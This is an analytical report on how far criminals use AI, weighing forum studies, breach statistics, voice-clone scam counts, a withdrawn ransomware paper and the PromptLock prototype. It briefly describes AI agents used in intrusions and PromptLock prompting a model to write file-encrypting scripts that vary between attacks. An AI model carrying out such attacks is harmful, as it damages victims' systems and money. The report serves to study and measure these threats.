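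Hughes and colleagues argue that showing an attack is feasible is a poor guide to whether criminals will adopt it. They give the example of Rowhammer, a technique for corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Researchers have studied such complex attacks for years, but ordinary criminals hardly use them. A laboratory has expert staff, good equipment and time to try again, and it doesn't have to make a profit.

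AI's uplift to criminals has to be measured against the cheap, working tools they can usually use instead. Forums are full of scripts, website templates and stolen data, and people with no technical skill can rent whole attacks as a service. An AI system that writes working malware adds little for someone who can already buy working malware with customer support.

Writing code is also a small part of most criminal businesses. A hypothetical operator of a "booter", a service that knocks websites offline for paying customers, works 40 hours a week and spends 5 of them programming. He spends the rest answering customers, replacing servers and turning his takings into usable money. If AI halves his programming time, he saves two and a half hours, or about 6 per cent of his week. Even if AI did all the programming, he would save only an eighth of his time and would gain no customers. An AI tool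 that handled customers or moved money could help him much more, though a demonstration of it would be less alarming.

Criminals also find it hard to profit from new ideas. Unlike a legitimate start-up, which investors can support through years of losses, a criminal one has no outside investors, can't easily trust its partners and may lose everything in a police raid. If a method does work, others copy it until the profits disappear, as the search-engine fraudsters found. The security firm ReliaQuest similarly observes that offensive AI tools are expensive to build and unreliable, which helps explain why underground sellers mostly sell access to existing models.

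This argument explains why criminals ignore many laboratory results, but it doesn't show that they will continue to. Vibe coding spread through the forums as soon as a legitimate company sold a product that was good and cheap enough. Hughes and colleagues accept that if ordinary businesses automate whole jobs with AI agents, new criminal markets will probably follow. A demonstration is a better guide to future crime once somebody has packaged the method so that customers can use it without understanding it. Free hacking agents such as PentAGI are a step toward such packaging.

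### What people leave out on forums

Open forums are a poor source of evidence about the most capable attackers. The study doesn't cover intelligence agencies, closed gangs or people who talk only in private, and some criminal communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. It also provides little evidence about deepfake fraud against companies, which the researchers think is mostly the work of more professional groups. The vetted forums that Dupont and colleagues studied provide some of the missing evidence, but members there may also keep their most valuable methods to themselves. Some forum participants who appear to be criminals are undercover security analysts.

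Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, it would not have stayed secret, because forum members love to sell guides, tools and services, and somebody would have started selling the method. They found no market for AI services that set up criminal servers or manage networks of hijacked computers, although both seemed technically possible. The argument is reasonable for methods that many people use, but weaker for a method known to a few, who would lose their advantage by selling it. One forum user made the same point about fraud, saying that the few who succeed don't want attention.

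A drop in the number of threads about a tool can also mean either that users gave up on it or that it became routine, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Talk about Dark AI declined, which the researchers interpret as disappointment. Talk about automated article-writing declined too, but they suggest that the method had matured and people no longer needed to discuss it. Both interpretations are plausible because users had reported success with articles and very little with Dark AI.

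Word counts are a limited measure of how far cybercriminals have taken up AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions. Of 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, 1,102 (0.30 per cent) matched. The hacking community accounted for 62 per cent of the matches. The communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money together had only eight.

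These numbers suggest that people who build tools are more interested in AI than people who carry out the fraud. But the 0.30 per cent measures discussion rather than use, and the period it covers includes almost five years before ChatGPT existed. The expressions were mostly product names and technical terms, so a post that said only "I used AI" would not have counted. A money launderer who had a chatbot write a letter to a bank might not think to mention it. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people who carry out fraud rarely use AI, have yet to take it up, or don't discuss it.

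### How intruders got in

Breach investigators start with the victim, so they can study attackers who never post on a forum. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published figures from its 2025 investigations in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Where it could identify how the intruders first got in, software flaws were the most common route, at 32 per cent. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks someone into giving access, came second at 11 per cent. Email phishing accounted for 6 per cent, down from 14 per cent in 2024.

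Verizon's annual study draws on a wider range of sources, including police forces and incident-response firms. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Software flaws were again the most common way attackers got in, at 31 per cent, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that misused passwords and other credentials accounted for 13 per cent.

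None of these percentages measures the share of attacks that used AI. An exploit counts whether a person or a model wrote it, and voice phishing includes human callers. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) has a headline that wrongly applies the 31 per cent to AI-assisted attacks.

The share of breaches that began with software flaws rose sharply from 20 per cent the year before, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for such flaws. Organisations had also become slower to fix flaws. They had fully fixed only 26 per cent of those on an official American list of flaws under active attack, compared with 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median repair took 43 days instead of 32. Verizon says that AI has helped attackers exploit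 known flaws within hours instead of months, but its announcement doesn't give the number of breaches this caused.

The entry figures still limit some claims about AI. Even if a model had written every phishing email in Mandiant's cases, those emails would have started only 6 per cent of the intrusions. Email's share of Mandiant's breaches fell during this period, even as Hao and colleagues found AI's share of malicious email rising. Better-written emails evidently did not make email a more important way into the organisations that Mandiant investigates. Phishing's true share may be somewhat higher than 6 per cent, because some intruders take over access that another gang gained earlier, possibly through phishing. Such takeovers were the most common starting point in Mandiant's ransomware cases, at 30 per cent.

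Speed is also unreliable evidence of AI use. The median time between one group breaking in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to sell the access on a market, but now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

Mandiant concludes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This judgement about causes is compatible with widespread AI use. In one investigation, malware used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to search for login tokens. If an attacker uses an AI agent to find an unpatched server, both the agent and the missing patch contribute to the breach. An investigator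 who sees only the server may be unable to tell that an agent was used.

### Why the threat reports can also be right

The threat reports describe AI agents breaking into dozens of organisations, while the forum studies describe people struggling to sell AI-written software. Much of the difference arises because the sources cover different groups of people and their data end at different times.

| Evidence | Who or what it includes | Latest data |
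|---|---|---|
| AI companies' threat reports | AI users whom a company detected and chose to describe | November 2026 |
| Hughes and colleagues | people who discuss cybercrime on open forums | July 2026 |
| Mandiant | breaches that it investigated | December 2025 |
| Verizon | breaches known to its contributors | October 2025 |

All 832 of the banned accounts that Anthropic studied used AI by definition, so they can't show what share of attackers do.

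An invented example shows how the sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose 50 of 10,000 cybercriminals use AI agents to break into companies. An AI company catches 20 of the 50 and publishes the five most striking cases. Researchers who read the posts of 500 randomly chosen criminals should expect to find two or three of the 50, or fewer if those people keep quiet. The researchers correctly report that most criminals have changed little.

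Suppose each of the 50 breaks into ten companies, while the other 9,950 criminals manage 50 break-ins between them. Half of one per cent of the criminals account for 500 of the 550 breaches, or 91 per cent. Breach investigators might attribute all 500 to unrepaired software or stolen passwords without learning that an AI agent carried them out. AI would be behind most of the damage even though most criminals gained little from it. Nobody has measured how concentrated the real damage is, so the forum studies can't rule out a serious problem caused by a few people.

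Anthropic and Talos disagree about how much skill attackers still need, and differences in sampling don't settle this. Hughes and colleagues' findings support Talos. The forums had many frustrated beginners, which suggests that the low-skilled attacker who breached at least 14 companies was unusual, at least up to July 2026.

The breach data are too old to show whether that has changed, because they end before most of the cases in Anthropic's and Google's 2026 reports. Newer data will help only if investigators record, for each breach, whether they looked for signs of AI use and what they found. If they don't record whether they looked, the absence of any recorded AI use could mean either that the attacker used none or that nobody checked.

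## How common are voice-clone and deepfake scams?

Fraudsters have used cloned voices and deepfakes to steal real money, but nobody knows how often. Published figures range from fewer than five reports in Australia over about two years to one in four adults across seven countries. They differ so widely because each measures something different.

### What is well established

A voice clone needs little audio and costs almost nothing. Current systems can produce new sentences in a particular person's voice from a short recording, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). In a test described in *AI voice scams*, the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE paid US$1.10 a month for an online service and uploaded a journalist's phone recordings, which were similar in quality to the sound on a social media video. Early versions of the clone slipped into an English accent. Later ones sounded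 quite like the journalist, although they lacked some of the emotion of a person in trouble.

Listeners are poor at spotting voice clones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that participants took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. The first result matters more to a scammer, who needs the voice to pass for the right person.

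Listeners have done better in some experiments. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites two studies from 2024 in which people identified speech correctly 72 and 73 per cent of the time. But the 73 per cent figure is based partly on a 2021 collection of samples, and synthetic speech has improved since. Listeners in the scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues did worse than guessing, and were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had.

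Brief training doesn't seem to help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at recognising it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that people tended to call clones human, though AI voices did not seem more human than real ones overall.

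These results may overstate how easily a clone of a daughter's voice would fool her mother, who knows that voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's. In *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, a 2023 podcast episode from AARP, an American organisation for older people, the computer security professor Jonathan Anderson describes cloning his own voice. He thought the clone sounded a lot like him, but his wife thought it sounded like a computer imitating him. This is only one couple's experience, and his wife wasn't hearing the voice sob over the phone, as a scam victim might.

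The best-known theft took place at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong in 2024. Fraudsters staged a video call in which deepfakes of the company's executives told an employee to transfer money. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Voice Cloning Scams More Convincing; Don't Panic* describes the case without naming the company and puts the loss at $25 million. Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The case shows that a deepfake scam can succeed against a large company with professional staff, but a single case can't show how common such scams are.

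Evidence about a scam is also better when the target is suspicious from the start. Dee Madigan, an Australian advertising executive, received an investment message from an account posing as Steven Miles, then the premier of Queensland. She knew Miles, so she asked the scammer to call her, expecting that to end the exchange. According to CHOICE, she then heard his voice on the phone, "slightly robotic" but recognisable, claiming to be too busy to talk. She also received a follow-up audio message, so unlike most victims of family-emergency calls, she had a recording that an expert could examine.

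### What the FBI counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most detailed official figures. It covers complaints about online crime that the public submitted to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025.

| | AI-related | All complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |
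| Investment fraud losses | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud losses | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise losses | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |

A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used AI. That would include a complaint from a woman who thinks a caller cloned her daughter's voice, and one from a man who put his savings into a fake trading platform that promised to pick shares with AI, even if the fraudsters never used AI. It would exclude a complaint from someone who talked to a chatbot for weeks and believed it was a person, because the complaint wouldn't mention AI.

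The figure could therefore be too high or too low. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true only if the AI-enabled losses missing from the figure are at least as large as the losses wrongly included in it, and nobody has measured either. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but the FBI's definition doesn't require confirmation.

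The FBI encourages this misreading by using complaints "reporting AI-related information", scams "with a likely AI-nexus" and scams "involving AI" interchangeably in its report. It also argues that the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. That may be so, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

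The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which costs its victims far more than most crimes, makes up a much larger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 for all of them. Even that smaller gap doesn't measure how much AI adds to a fraudster's takings, because someone who has lost more money may write a longer complaint and so be more likely to mention AI.

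The FBI puts losses from "distress scams", which are calls from a supposed relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of all AI-related losses, while investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent. The FBI doesn't give the number of distress scam complaints, and it's unclear from its wording whether the $5 million includes calls in which nobody suspected a clone. Its breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, because the types listed add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints.

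People aged 60 and over, the supposed targets of the grandparent scam, mentioned AI in 1.6 per cent of their complaints, compared with 2.4 per cent for everyone else. They may encounter AI less often in the scams they report, or they may recognise it less often; the complaints don't show which. They also don't show a trend, because the FBI did not use the AI label before 2025. If the number rises in 2026, some of the increase may come from victims who have since read about AI scams.

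### Fewer than five reports, or one adult in four

According to CHOICE, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre had received fewer than five reports since 2022 in which it suspected that scammers had used AI to clone a voice or video. CHOICE's article is undated, but it describes Steven Miles as Queensland's premier, an office he held from December 2023 to October 2024. The count covers about two years and is now more than two years old, which is too old to use as a current figure. At the time, CHOICE thought such scams were at an early stage in Australia.

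In a survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries, published by the security company McAfee in 2023, one in four said they had encountered an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. About one in ten said it had happened to them. If one in ten American adults had encountered such a scam, that would be about 26 million people, more than a thousand times the number of AI-related complaints of every kind that the FBI received in 2025.

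| Count | What had to happen | Who judged that AI was involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | someone complained and mentioned AI | usually the person complaining | 22,364 complaints |
| National Anti-Scam Centre, 2022 to about 2024 | someone reported a scam | the centre | fewer than 5 reports |
| McAfee, 2023 | someone remembered meeting a scam, or hearing of one | the person answering | 1 adult in 4 |

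Asking people about their acquaintances inflates a survey's result. If 1 per cent of people have had a certain kind of call, and everyone has 15 friends and relatives who would mention it, about 14 per cent of people will know someone who has had one. Several people can also report the same call. McAfee sells protection against scams, which is a reason to examine how it worded the question, but the survey could give a high figure even if the company had nothing to gain from it.

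Official counts, by contrast, are too low because most victims never complain. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer body. The underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so the share may have changed.

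All of these counts could be accurate at the same time. Suppose 10,000 people get a call in what they believe is a cloned voice; 9,500 hang up and do nothing more, and 500 lose money. If 4.8 per cent of those 500 complain, an agency that counts every mention of AI will record 24 cases. An agency that requires evidence beyond the victim's impression might suspect cloning in two or three. A survey could count all 10,000 people and their friends. None of these counts would measure how many of the 10,000 calls really used a clone.

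### "It was my daughter's voice"

In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told Congress about a call in which she heard her daughter Brianna sobbing that bad men had her. She had no doubt about the voice, saying in testimony that AARP broadcast, "It was my daughter's voice. It was her cries; it was her sobs." A man took over the call and demanded a million dollars, then lowered his demand to $50,000 in cash. DeStefano found her daughter safe at home and sent nothing.

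The suggestion of AI came from the emergency services. Another mother had phoned them, and she told DeStefano that they knew of an AI scam that could use someone's voice. That explanation may have been right, but it was based on other cases rather than anything in this one. The podcast's host, Bob Sullivan, acknowledged that the evidence for such scams at the time consisted of "scattered anecdotes".

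Frank on Fraud's *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam* describes a similar call to a mother in Illinois. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising about an accident. A man said he had taken the daughter because she had photographed him doing something illegal. He kept the mother on the phone for hours, had her drive from place to place and got her to send thousands of dollars from a Walmart. He let her speak to the "daughter" two or three times, and the voice answered.

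When she posted her story on Reddit, other users doubted that the caller had used AI. A moderator of a forum about scams wrote that neither her post nor any earlier one contained evidence of a machine-generated voice. The moderator explained that many people sound alike on the phone because phone lines carry only a narrow range of frequencies, and that frightened people misidentify voices. Others thought live cloning was not yet good enough and that the gang probably had a young woman working for it. They also pointed out that the scam, which is older than voice cloning, doesn't need AI.

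The technical objection is much weaker now than when CHOICE published its article. At that time, most tools could deliver only short prepared messages, so a voice that answered questions was a reason to suspect a human. In response to the objection, Frank on Fraud said that companies were already selling tools for live conversation in a cloned voice. It also quoted someone who claimed to work in fraud prevention and described scammers typing answers for a clone to speak.

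Scammers can impersonate a relative without cloning a voice, but that doesn't show that they rarely use clones. A gang might still pay a dollar a month for software that makes a few more victims believe the call. The work involved is a stronger reason to think that clone scams are uncommon. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that helps victims, reasoned in 2024 that criminals prefer attacks they can automate and aim at large groups. A clone requires them to pick a person, find a recording and identify a relative. The centre therefore considered the risk low for most individuals and higher for businesses. AI tools that search the internet for recordings and family connections would reduce that work, and the centre noted that criminals were already using them.

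Neither the mothers nor the sceptics can prove their case. The post contained no evidence of a synthetic voice, as the moderator said, or of a human actor. Few people record calls from numbers they don't recognise, so an investigator should expect to find no recording whichever kind of voice the gang used.

The poor quality of phone audio doesn't settle whether a voice was cloned either. The moderator mentioned it to explain how a stranger could pass for someone's daughter, while Anderson, in the AARP episode, used it to explain how an imperfect clone could. If a bad line and a panicking listener make both impostors more convincing, the listener's certainty is less useful for distinguishing a clone from a stranger's voice.

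### How much a victim's certainty is worth

A victim's certainty is evidence of a clone only if victims are certain more often after clone calls than after calls from human actors. Nobody has measured either rate in real scams, so the numbers in this example are invented.

If few scam calls use voice clones, most victims who say "it was exactly her voice" may have heard a human actor. Suppose that 5 per cent of family-emergency scam calls use a clone, and that 80 per cent of victims say this after a clone call, compared with 30 per cent after a call from an actor. Out of 1,000 calls, 50 would use a clone, and 40 of those victims would say it was exactly her voice. The other 950 would use an actor, and 285 of those victims would say the same. Only 40 of the 325 victims who said it, or about 12 per cent, would have heard a clone.

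Now suppose that half of the calls use a clone, and everything else stays the same. Out of 1,000 calls, 400 victims who heard a clone and 150 who heard an actor are certain. Victims who are certain are now right about 73 per cent of the time (400 out of 550), even though they are no better at recognising voices than before and tell the same story with the same conviction.

In general, if *p* is the share of calls that use a clone, the chance that a certain victim heard one is:

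0.8p / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p))

| Share of calls that use a clone | Chance that a certain victim heard one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

In this example, the listener's certainty multiplies the odds of a clone by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, whatever the base rate. Someone who starts out thinking that clones are rare should still conclude that this caller was probably human, while someone who thinks they are common should conclude that the voice was probably cloned. DeStefano's supporters and the sceptics on Reddit could agree about how reliable frightened listeners are and still disagree about the calls, because they start from different estimates of how common clones are.

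The share of calls that use a clone can be estimated from the share of victims who are certain, but the result is extremely sensitive to the assumed rates. If a fraction *q* of all victims are certain, then the share of calls that use a clone is p = (q − 0.3) / 0.5. When 32.5 per cent of victims are certain, the formula gives 5 per cent, as it should. If human actors convince 25 per cent of victims instead of 30, the estimate rises to about 14 per cent. If actors convince 32 per cent, it falls to about 1 per cent.

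Researchers could measure those rates by playing volunteers a clone of a relative and a stranger pretending to be that relative, both crying over a phone line, with everyone's consent. Even then, the stories that reach a newspaper or a forum would be a biased sample, because victims who thought the voice only might have been their relative's are less likely to post about it. Without an independent estimate of the base rate, testimony can't show how common clones are, no matter how many victims come forward.

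### How "escalating" became "unclassifiable"

The missing base rate also makes it hard to tell whether these scams are becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues compare the trend in harm with the trend in exposure. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they labelled both deepfake investment scams and voice-clone fraud "escalating", the category that calls for an urgent response. By July they had relabelled deepfake investment scams "unclassifiable", mainly because they had changed the definition of exposure.

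| Deepfake investment scams | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what counts as exposed | adults whom scammers could reach | scam approaches that people received |
| Exposure | flat | probably rising, by an unknown amount |
| Harm | rising | probably rising |
| Classification | escalating | unclassifiable |

In April they counted about 249 million American adults as exposed to online investment scams. That number hardly changes from year to year, so any increase in recorded harm raised harm per exposure by about the same percentage.

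The April analysis of voice-clone fraud has the same weakness. The AI Incident Database had 11 matching entries for 2022 and 2023, and 101 for 2024 and 2025. The researchers compared this roughly tenfold rise with about 257 million adults with a phone, so harm per exposure appeared to rise sharply. But reported losses from impostor scams of every kind rose by only 9.3 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Voice-clone fraud may have grown quickly within that total, or more journalists may have started writing about it, and the database entries can't show which. The estimated number of victims in the later period ranged from 20,918 to about 4 million.

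The July version uses a better definition of exposure, but nobody has data for it. FBI complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Reports from security companies suggested that deepfake attempts were increasing at least as fast. Mengesha and colleagues guessed that exposure was more likely than not growing faster than harm. If so, the scams would be "mitigating", meaning that each attempt is less likely to succeed. People might be learning to recognise them, but the success rate could also fall because cheap deepfakes let fraudsters advertise to far more people who would never have invested anyway.

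The July version no longer includes a worked case of voice-clone fraud. The researchers still think it can be classified, but only relative to the number of people who could receive a call, which they describe as "a rather weak denominator". They would prefer to use the number of people scammers actually target, and argue that even a crude estimate would be useful.

One of their figures could easily be quoted out of context. They estimate that cryptocurrency investment fraud had 1.24 million victims in 2025, which they get by multiplying the number of complaints to the FBI by about 20 to allow for victims who don't complain. They describe these as victims of "deepfake enabled" scams, but add that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes, so the estimate doesn't show how many victims saw one.

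### What data would fix the denominator

To measure how common clones are, researchers need a fair sample of scam calls and a reliable way to tell which voices are synthetic. Several organisations could supply part of this:

- Phone companies could estimate the number of scam calls. Honeypots miss gangs that choose victims by their families, but researchers could give some of the numbers invented owners, with relatives and voice recordings that a scammer could find online.
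- Volunteers could let their phones record calls from unknown numbers. Such a panel would capture failed attempts, which seldom appear in complaints or court files.
- Voice-cloning companies could search their records for scripts about accidents, bail and kidnapping, and check whether a victim's recording matches something their software produced. They would miss clones that criminals made on their own computers.
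- The FBI could ask people why they think AI was involved, whether the voice answered questions and whether a recording exists. Its investigators could then follow up a random sample of complaints, including ones that don't mention AI.
- Statistical agencies could ask a random sample of the public about impostor calls of every kind, and raise the subject of AI only afterwards.

If 5 per cent of family-emergency calls use a cloned voice, about 450 randomly chosen recordings would be enough to estimate that share to within roughly two percentage points. The harder part would be classifying them. A detector that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of human voices would produce about 43 false alarms in a sample with only 22 or 23 clones. Researchers would first have to test the detector on phone calls with voices they knew to be human or cloned, including some with people crying, and then correct the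 count for the detector's errors.

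## How do exaggerated claims about AI attacks spread?

When nobody has measured how common a threat is, people will repeat almost any precise number, especially one from a well-known university. In 2025 the security press reported that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. The figure came from a working paper, which its publisher withdrew later that year after security researchers challenged it.

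### Where the 80 per cent came from

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83 per cent of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of its four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and the other two worked at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

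They labelled eight gangs "AI-enabled", added up all the attacks by those gangs, and divided by the total:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

2,272 / 2,811 = 80.83%

Every attack by a labelled gang therefore counted as an AI attack. The paper describes no check on whether AI played a part in individual attacks. This matters most for LockBit, which contributed 815 attacks. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, says in *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023) that LockBit supplies its software to many unconnected affiliates, whose methods vary widely. If all eight gangs used AI, but only in one attack in ten, AI would have played a part in about 227 attacks, or 8 per cent of the total. The paper's method would still give 80.83 per cent.

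The total is also doubtful. The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but another of its tables lists ten gangs whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The ten are the eight labelled gangs plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The total therefore seems to leave out every other gang, including Clop, which the paper elsewhere calls "a strong example of AI-powered ransomware". The table's heading also describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", which would make the AI-associated share of the total 100 per cent.

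The 80.83 per cent figure appears to be eight gangs' share of the attacks carried out by a group of ten. The calculation would give the same result even if none of the gangs had ever used AI.

### The evidence for the labels

Siegel and colleagues cite CISA advisories for four of the eight gangs. These four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 supposed AI attacks. The LockBit advisory mentions AI once, in advice on training staff to recognise phishing, and doesn't suggest that LockBit used it. The other three are CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) on RansomHub, CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) on ALPHV and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) on Black Basta. They explain in detail how the gangs broke in, moved through networks and locked files, but none describes any use of AI.

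For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. That is a forecast, so it can't support a count for 2024. For Cactus and DragonForce, the paper cites security companies' posts about individual attacks. For a longer list of 29 criminal and state-backed groups, it also cites a Microsoft article and a public list on GitHub, but doesn't show which of them supports which label.

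The evidence is much better for FunkSec, the smallest of the eight. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes signs that the gang wrote its ransomware with AI. The comments in the code were in perfect English, although the gang's members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The members also linked the ransomware's development to AI in their own messages and released a chatbot for criminal work.

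Check Point doubted that the FunkSec gang had attacked as many victims as it claimed. FunkSec listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, the most of any gang that month, but some of the data it published came from older leaks by hacktivists. One of its promoters asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that none of the listed victims had publicly confirmed an attack.

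If FunkSec were the only gang with the label, the paper's figure would fall to 2.6 per cent, and even that would rely on FunkSec's own claims about its victims. Siegel and colleagues also attribute 34 attacks in 2023 to FunkSec, although Check Point says the gang emerged in late 2024.

Some of the paper's other examples are ordinary automation labeled as AI. It presents WannaCry and NotPetya, malware that spread from computer to computer in 2017, as "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". It includes Emotet for "AI-like features" such as guessing weak passwords. By this standard, almost any malware that runs without constant supervision would count as an AI attack. The paper also presents EyeSpy as a recent automated attack, but the title of the cited source describes it as a proof of concept.

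### How the claim grew

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) linked to the paper. MIT Sloan also published an article about it, titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence" according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which summarizes reporting by The Register. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the security news site SecureWorld, Sivesind (2025) told readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, the technology site TechRadar inverted the claim, reporting that only a small share of ransomware did not use AI.

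| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Main text of the paper | Gangs that use AI carried out 80.83% of attacks |
| Summary of the paper | AI "drives" 80% of attacks |
| MIT Sloan's article | 80% of attacks "use" AI |
| Sivesind | AI "powered" 80.83% of attacks |
| TechRadar's first article | Only 20% of ransomware is not "powered by" AI |

The later versions turn the main text's claim about criminals into a claim about attacks. CrowdStrike's press release on "AI-enabled adversaries" made the same change. TechRadar's version is also wrong about the remaining fifth of the attacks, which came from gangs without the label. Nobody had shown that those gangs avoided AI. The stronger claim was already in the paper's own summary, so the reporters didn't have to invent it.

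A table in the paper lists 189 attacks for ALPHV and 155 for Black Basta, but the text above it reverses the two numbers. Sivesind repeats the 189 for ALPHV without mentioning the conflict, which suggests that little checking took place. Readers may also have been less likely to question the 80.83 per cent figure because its decimal places make it look like a measurement.

### The withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes him objecting that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI, a claim that was untrue and that it gave no evidence for. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology. MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based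 on some recent reviews". It also gave its article a more neutral title, according to Techzine, a technology news site.

Siegel replied that the team was working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the paper's main points were the growing use of AI in ransomware, the need to "find a way to measure it", and the steps companies could take to prepare. Such a measurement is needed, but the paper had claimed to provide one already.

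Critics also complained that the paper did not disclose a conflict of interest. Its title page names the two Safe Security employees, so readers could see the company had taken part. But Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on the company's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper urges companies to adopt AI-based defences, and cites a post on Safe Security's website for one of them. Siegel's reply, as TechRadar quotes it, doesn't address the complaint.

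The arithmetic and the citations are enough to show that the figure had no sound basis. The company stood to benefit from the figure, which doesn't prove it wrong but may help explain why nobody on the team questioned it.

TechRadar and Techzine also report that Google's AI-generated search summary found no support for the figure. This is weak evidence, because such summaries draw on web pages and may have repeated the critics' claims.

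### PromptLock

Even a mostly accurate report can mislead, as happened with PromptLock, a New York University prototype that ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET said from the start that it had not seen the program used in an attack, but some coverage attributed it to criminals.

ESET found that the program sent built-in prompts to an open-weight OpenAI model. The model then wrote small scripts to search the victim's files, copy selected data and encrypt it. Because the model writes new scripts each time, they can differ between attacks, which makes them harder for security software to recognise. A function for destroying data appeared unfinished.

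ESET (2025) put "the first AI-powered ransomware" in the headline of its 27 August press release and "proof of concept" further down. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

The "hackers" were the university's researchers, who had built the program, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* attributes the confusion to the team uploading the prototype to VirusTotal, where ESET found it.

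ESET and NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, have both confirmed the origin. NYU Tandon says ESET learned of it two days after the announcement, and ESET says the researchers' prototype "closely resembles" the samples it had found.

Some of the drama remained after the correction. ESET still describes the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but many readers will think it means a crime. The university presented its prototype on a page titled *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*. The entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) in the OECD's monitor gives the correct origin and states that the program has caused no actual harm, but anyone who counts the monitor's entries without reading them would still include it.

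### The warning about saying "yes"

People often encounter exaggerated claims as advice. One popular warning is never to say "yes" to an unknown caller, because criminals could use the recording to clone your voice. The same advice circulated before voice cloning was cheap, but for a different reason. In 2017 American regulators warned of callers who asked "Can you hear me?" and recorded the answer, supposedly so that they could use the "yes" to authorise charges.

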